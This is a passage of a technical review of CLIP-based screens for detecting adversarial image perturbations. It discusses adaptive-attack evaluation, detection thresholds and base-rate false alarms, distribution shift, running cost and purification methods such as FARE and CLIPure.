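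Two of the 12 are forerunners of GeoDetect's scores. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues would imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, compared with 59% for the best classifier in the comparison. The LID detector of Ma and colleagues would imply at least 99% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 2.1, compared with 72% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several detectors with stronger attacks.

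The same reasoning applies to CLIP-based screens. GeoDetect's AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 means some threshold made no errors in the test. If this held for every perturbation up to 8/255, there would be a classifier that loses no accuracy to perturbations up to 4/255. But in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison, which used a slightly larger budget, the AUROC of k-NN on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.2%.

Multi-Shield's results would also imply a large advance in robust classification. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it fails on 7.3% of clean images and 8.2% of crafted ones, so it succeeds on both versions of at least 84.5% of the photographs. If no attack within 8/255 could do better, this would imply a robust accuracy of at least 84.5% at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%, and it was adversarially trained, unlike the models in this version of Multi-Shield. The result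 is therefore better read as a measurement of how Multi-Shield handles one attack on the classifier.

The argument covers only attacks measured by a distance in which two changes of size 4/255 add up to at most 8/255. It does not cover patch attacks under the usual measure, the number of pixels in one connected area, because two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one small patch.

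The argument also assumes the attacker can find the worst image within the budget. A screen that fails under this assumption may still stop people who reuse published attacks without knowing about the screen.

### Making the attacker fool two models

One reply to these results is that a screen with a separate classifier forces the attacker to fool two models at once. How much this helps depends on what the screen checks.

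A crafted image passes a distance-based check if its embedding is normal. The clean photograph's embedding already is, so the attacker has to change the classifier's answer without moving the embedding much. Multi-Shield accepts an image only if the classifier and CLIP give it the same label, so the attacker normally has to fool CLIP as well.

Xu and colleagues found that attacks computed on CLIP can transfer to separate classifiers, so fooling both the screen and the model it protects may take little more effort than fooling one. Attacks also transfer well between systems that share an encoder. *Robust CLIP* describes attacks on OpenFlamingo, which writes captions using CLIP's image encoder. The images made for those attacks also reduced the caption score of LLaVA, which uses the same encoder with a different language model, from about 115 to 25.5.

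Ensembles, which average the scores of several models, can also help. Fort found that they were among the most effective ways to resist attacks. However, an attacker who knows all the models can target the average just like a single score. Tramèr's proof also applies to ensembles, because it treats the classifier and all its detectors as one system that accepts or rejects an image.

### Robustly trained encoders

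A defender can also train the encoder so that small perturbations cannot move an embedding far. FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder with this loss:

L(x) = max over z within the budget of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f is the new one, x is a clean image and z is an altered version of it. Training searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The method needs no labels or text, and the fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

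This addresses the problem of matching embeddings. If the loss for an image is L, the new embeddings of the clean image and of every altered version within the attack budget lie within √L of the same point, so no such attack can move the embedding by more than 2√L. If the embeddings of all clean corgi images are further than that from a clean beagle image's embedding, an altered version of the beagle image cannot match any of them. In practice, researchers estimate the loss by running an attack, so the bound is not guaranteed for a new image.

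The table shows average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE should help a screen that compares labels. If an attack makes a separate classifier label a beagle as a corgi, the robust encoder is more likely to still label it a beagle, and the mismatch reveals the attack. However, the screen may also reject many clean images. On satellite images, the version trained at 4/255 classifies 18.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 62.6% for ordinary CLIP.

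A robust encoder could have the opposite effect on distance scores, because it reduces the movement that they detect. Fewer attacks would succeed, but those that did might be harder to detect, as already happens with stability signals. The main experiments in *Robust CLIP* test classification and language tasks, not detection, so this effect remains to be measured.

Tramèr's construction would turn the version of FARE trained at 4/255 into a detector for attacks up to 8/255, but with a robust accuracy of about 32% on these datasets. The detector would also classify only about 32% of clean images correctly, and it would need the impractical search.

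Robust encoders offer some protection against attackers who craft images using a different model. Images crafted against ordinary CLIP did not transfer to captioning systems with FARE encoders. But the FARE models are public too, so a defender cannot assume an attacker lacks access to them.

### What a credible evaluation needs

A test of resistance to adaptive attacks should give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the encoder and the screen. The attack should target the whole system, and researchers should adjust it for each screen instead of reusing the same settings. They also need to publish its budget, number of steps and other settings so that others can judge its strength.

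The main result should be the share of photographs for which the attack both fools the classifier and passes the screen at a threshold fixed in advance. If an attack alters 1,000 photographs, 650 of the results fool the classifier, and 200 of those pass the screen, the attack has succeeded on 20% of the photographs. An AUROC computed over all 1,000 also includes the 350 images that did not fool the classifier, and the 20% success rate cannot be determined from it.

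To allow comparison with robust classifiers, Tramèr asks researchers to report the robust accuracy with detection. If a paper gives only error rates, a cautious estimate is

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error on clean images)

With 5% false alarms, 10% misses and a classifier error of 8%, the implied robust accuracy at half the attack budget is at least 77%. Researchers can compare this figure with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers at that smaller budget. If it is much higher, they should suspect that the attack used to test the screen was too weak. An AUROC alone is not enough for this calculation.

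Simple checks can also reveal a weak attack. An adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the ordinary one, and extra steps should not make it less successful. In *Robust CLIP*, attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence succeeded much less often with 500 steps than with 10,000.

The attacker's success rate should also rise with the budget, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the photograph with a clean one of another class. Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits whose developers reported at most 5% misses and 20% false alarms under an adaptive attack. The attack's budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so a strong attack would have made the detector no better than guessing.

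## Thresholds, false alarms and cost

A screen needs a threshold to flag anything, but many published tests report only AUROC, which does not depend on one. The threshold determines how many clean images the screen flags. If attacks are rare, nearly all the images it flags will be clean.

### Setting the threshold

An operator who has only clean images can score them and choose a threshold that most of them pass. Peng and colleagues describe this as the typical approach in OOD detection and give 95% as an example. With 1,000 clean images, the operator would put the threshold just below the 50th highest score. The false alarm rate is then about 5% whatever the attack, provided that later clean images resemble these 1,000, but the operator still doesn't know the detection rate.

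Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate requires a large set of clean images. Krakover and colleagues compute A4D's weights from 200 clean images and report AUROC without choosing a threshold. If an operator used 200 images to set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, the actual rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Even a threshold at the highest of the 200 scores would flag about 0.5% of new clean images on average.

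An operator who has both clean and crafted images can choose the threshold that best separates them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues calibrate GeoDetect on equal numbers of clean and crafted images, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose a threshold on validation data. The operator can then estimate the detection rate, but only for attacks like those in the calibration set. The false alarm rate still depends on how closely later clean images resemble those used to set the threshold.

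Calibrating on equal numbers of crafted and clean images also assumes that half of incoming images are crafted. Suppose a logistic regression fitted to such a set, like the one GeoDetect uses for LID, gives an image a 99% probability of being crafted, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one incoming image in 10,000 is crafted, the operator has to divide those odds by 9,999, and the probability falls to about 1%.

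### When crafted images are rare

In the response-profile ablation on CIFAR-10, the full detector caught 92.85% of adversarial images at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean ones. If a website received one million images, 100 of them adversarial, those rates would produce about 93 true alarms and 50,000 false ones. About one alarm in 540 would be real.

The table shows how this share depends on how common the attacks are, with the same detector and threshold.

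| Crafted images among all images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 67.4% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.19% |

The first row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of clean and crafted images, in which almost every alarm is correct.

For half the alarms on the website to be real, the screen could raise only about 93 false alarms among 999,900 clean images, a rate of about 0.009%. This is more than 500 times lower than 5%. The rate must actually be even lower, because a threshold this high would also make the screen miss more of the crafted images.

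A screen can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. In this example, it is worthwhile if stopping one crafted image prevents more harm than about 540 false alarms cause. That may be true where a wrong answer could injure someone and a false alarm only means taking another photograph, but it is unlikely for a website that sorts holiday pictures.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC measures how often a detector scores a crafted image as more suspicious than a clean one, so it does not change with the number of clean images in the traffic. The thresholds that matter here have false alarm rates below 0.01%, and together they can contribute at most 0.01 percentage points to the AUROC.

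Two screens with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently on the website. Suppose the first screen scores 99% of crafted images above every clean image and the remaining 1% below every clean image. The second scores 1% of clean images above every crafted image and the rest below every crafted image. Both have an AUROC of 99%. The first can catch 99 of the 100 crafted images without a false alarm, but the second cannot catch any without flagging about 10,000 clean images.

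Few papers report how their screens perform at low false alarm rates. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no detection rates for false alarm rates below 5%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report FPR95, and some of their values are well below 1%. For attacks on ALBEF's image embedding with ImageNet pictures, Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 0.20%. On the website, that would mean 95 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so 4.5% of alarms would be true.

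GeoDetect also reports many false-alarm rates of 0.00%, but its test sets are too small to show that the true rate is low enough. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues kept 20% of the clean and crafted images for evaluation, which leaves about 2,000 clean ones. If a screen raises no false alarms on 2,000 images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. That would produce 1,500 false alarms on the website. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 32,000 clean images with no false alarms.

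### Ordinary changes in the images

A false alarm rate measured on one set of clean images may not apply to another. Photographs differ in sensor noise, compression and sharpness, and CLIP's embeddings record some of these differences even when a person cannot see them.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They processed ImageNet pictures in different ways and trained a linear classifier to recognise the processing from the embedding alone. With CLIP and similar models, the classifier could identify the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for JPEG compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

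The type of camera also affects which images are close together. For a large CLIP model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 53% for a vision transformer trained on class labels. Because photographs in a general collection can also differ in subject, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one with a modern smartphone and one with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find its partner. A model that succeeded almost every time could drop below 85% when all the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

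These experiments suggest a problem for nearest-neighbour distance, although they did not test adversarial screens. If the clean reference set comes from older cameras, photographs from a new phone may be further from it, whatever their subject. A software update that changes how a popular phone compresses pictures could shift the scores of thousands of clean images at once.

Even a small shift in clean scores can raise the false alarm rate, and the proportional increase is larger at a stricter threshold. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and a new camera raises them by half a standard deviation. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean images now flags 12.6%, about 2.5 times as many. A stricter threshold that flagged 0.009% now flags 0.06%, more than six times as many.

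#### Different kinds of normal images

Peng and colleagues tested scores based on class names, using other versions of ImageNet as the normal data. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs, ImageNet-Sketch (ImageNet-S in the paper) contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, paintings and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar subjects, from results published in May 2026.

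| Normal images | MCM | NegLabel | Debiased negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.82% | 94.21% | 94.52% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.43% | 93.08% | 93.51% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.26% | 93.59% | 93.90% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68% | 94.54% | 94.83% |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16% | 87.94% | 89.09% |

MCM gets much worse on drawings and difficult photographs, while the scores that use negative labels fall by more than about one percentage point only on ImageNet-A. A drawing of a beagle may match "beagle" less strongly than a photograph does, which lowers its MCM score. But it probably still matches "beagle" better than thousands of unrelated words, which is enough for a high NegLabel score.

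As in the other tests with unfamiliar subjects, FPR95 here counts missed detections, not false alarms. For MCM, it rises from 43.93% when the normal images come from ImageNet to 80.88% when they come from ImageNet-A, with a separate threshold for each set. An operator who kept the ImageNet threshold for ImageNet-A would see more false alarms, but the published figures do not show how many.

#### Innocent noise and compression

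The main experiments on GeoDetect, A4D and response profiles do not measure false alarms on clean images with added noise or JPEG compression. Krakover and colleagues and Vashagh and Razavi-Far both leave robustness to changes in the data for future work. The closest evidence comes from work on other detectors. Ma and colleagues trained their LID detector to treat random noise as harmless, and the noise-based screen of Malik and colleagues flagged at least about 11% of clean satellite images.

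A4D is likely to be sensitive to non-adversarial noise because its prompts also describe that kind of noise. For example, "An image with noise" fits a photograph taken at night, and "An image with digital distortions" fits a heavily compressed one.

In the earlier example with two prompts, clean scores had a standard deviation of 1.22. Suppose a night photograph has a similarity of 0.225 to "An image with noise" and 0.20 to "An image with corrupted pixels". Its standardised similarities are 2.5 and 1, which give a score of about 2.5. That score is two standard deviations above the average, so a 5% threshold would flag it.

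Adding night photographs and compressed pictures to the clean reference set would reduce false alarms on such images, but it would also increase the spread of clean scores and let more crafted images through. The operator could also set a separate threshold for each source, such as satellite images or phone photographs, but an attacker who can choose or fake the source would choose the one with the most lenient threshold.

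Response profiles could also cause false alarms on blurred photographs. One of the weak transformations is a mild blur, which probably changes an already blurred picture less than a sharp one. The blurred picture would then be unusually stable, and the trained network might treat this as a sign of an attack.

An operator can notice a change in the false alarm rate without knowing which alarms are false. If only one image in 10,000 is adversarial, the share of images flagged is almost the same as the false alarm rate. A rise in that share from 5% to 12% would mean either many more attacks than usual or, more likely, a change in the clean images.

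### Running cost

A screen's running time depends mainly on how many times it runs the image encoder. MSP and nearest-neighbour distance run it once, while the full response-profile detector runs it four times because it also embeds three altered copies of the image. The table gives the published times per image. The A100 figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Screen | Graphics processor | Images per batch | Time per image |
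|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | A100 | 1 | 5.88 ms |
| k-NN | A100 | 1 | 6.01 ms |
| Mahalanobis | A100 | 1 | 6.12 ms |
| Response profiles, one view | A100 | 1 | 12.83 ms |
| Response profiles, four views | A100 | 1 | 29.27 ms |
| A4D | RTX 3090 | 64 | 9.1 ms |

The extra encoder passes account for only part of the difference. With one view, response profiles take about 7 ms longer than MSP, although both run the encoder once. Each further view adds about 5.5 ms, so computing the features seems to take longer than an encoder pass.

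The one-view version leaves out the stability features, without which the detection rate in the ablation fell to 86.55%.

A4D's time is not directly comparable with the others because the processor and batch size differ. Processing many images together usually lowers the average time per image, but an image may have to wait until the batch is full. The A100 measurements give the delay for a single image.

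Timings depend heavily on test conditions. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.36 ms per image for ordinary CLIP classification of CIFAR-10 pictures on an RTX 4090. MSP needs almost the same computation, but its time in the table is 16 times as long. The encoder, batch size and software could all contribute to this gap.

If CLIP is also the protected model, it has already computed the embedding, so a simple score adds very little time. The difference between k-NN and MSP in the table is 0.13 ms. If the protected model is a separate classifier, screening requires an additional full pass through the CLIP encoder.

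For the website with one million images, computing would take much less time than human review. On an A100, k-NN would take about 1.7 hours and the full response profiles about 8.1 hours. At 10 seconds per alarm, a person would need about 139 hours to review the 50,000 alarms.

### What to do with a flagged image

#### Rejection and human review

Rejecting every flagged image is simple, but each false alarm denies someone a service. The errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If a photographer's camera produces noisy pictures, the screen may reject most of them, and it will usually reject the same file again if the photographer retries.

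Human review can correct false alarms, but a reviewer usually cannot see a perturbation of 8/255. The reviewer should decide what the picture shows and compare that with the classifier's answer, rather than look for signs of tampering. This catches attacks that change the label, and a false alarm takes only the reviewer's time. When only one alarm in 540 is real, however, reviewers may stop paying close attention.

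#### A second detector

A second detector can check the flagged images before a person does. Suppose it also catches 92.85% of crafted images and flags 5% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. If the operator acts only when both detectors flag an image, about 86 true alarms and 2,500 false ones remain. A third such detector would leave 80 true alarms and 125 false ones, so 39% of the alarms would be real.

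Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. Two scores based on CLIP's embedding may both flag the same noisy night photograph, in which case the second removes few false alarms. A second detector that uses different information would be a better choice.

Running detectors in sequence also saves time. If k-NN checks every image and the full response profiles check only the 5% it flags, the average time per image is about 7.5 ms instead of 29 ms.

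*VALD* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Two quick detection stages let most clean images through. The rest go to a defence that needs more computation, because it alters the image in several ways and combines the model's responses. A false alarm then mainly adds computing time, but the combined answer can still be wrong. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model described three in most of the altered copies, and so did the final caption.

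#### Purification in CLIP's latent space

Purification is meant to undo an attack so that the classifier can still label the image. CLIPure changes the image embedding instead of the pixels, so it applies when CLIP itself is the classifier. The simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the prompt "a photo of a.", which names no class, before classifying it. CLIPure-Diff moves the embedding guided by a generative model of CLIP embeddings.

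Zhang and colleagues tested both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. They measured the times on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on crafted images | Time relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 1 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 76.3% | 72.6% | 1.14 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 73.1% | 65.0% | 27.8 |

According to these figures, a false alarm would do almost no harm with CLIPure-Cos, because clean images get the right label about as often after purification as before. The operator could purify every image and would need a screen only to record attacks or block the accounts behind them. Screening first makes more sense for slow methods. DiffPure, which purifies the pixels with a generative model, took 2.22 seconds per image, so it would need about 617 hours for one million images and about 31 hours for 50,000 flagged ones.

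However, the stated algorithm makes the result for CLIPure-Cos on crafted images hard to explain. The following calculation does not come from the paper. Let z be the image embedding and t₀ the embedding of the blank prompt, both of length 1, and let η be the step size. One step replaces z with

(1 − ηc) z + η t₀, where c = z · t₀

The length is then reset to its original value. After any number of steps, the embedding has the form a z + b t₀, and its similarity to class k is proportional to

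a sₖ + b qₖ

Here sₖ is the original similarity to class k, and qₖ is the similarity between the prompt for class k and the blank prompt. For small steps, a and b are positive. Each qₖ is the same for every image, so purification only gives each class a fixed bonus, scaled by a factor that depends on the image.

Such a bonus cannot repair attacks in both directions. If "beagle" has a larger bonus than "corgi", purification may correct a beagle that CLIP labels "corgi", but not a corgi that CLIP labels "beagle". Accuracy was 72.6% on crafted images, close to the 76.3% on clean ones. Purification probably didn't repair the crafted images, so the likely explanation is that AutoAttack often failed to find a successful perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also report good results against an attack designed for purification defences, but the same algebra applies to any attack.

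A simple test of CLIPure-Cos would be to purify images crafted to make ordinary CLIP choose the wrong class by a wide margin. If most keep their wrong labels, the operator should not rely on it to repair flagged images, even though it does little harm to clean ones.
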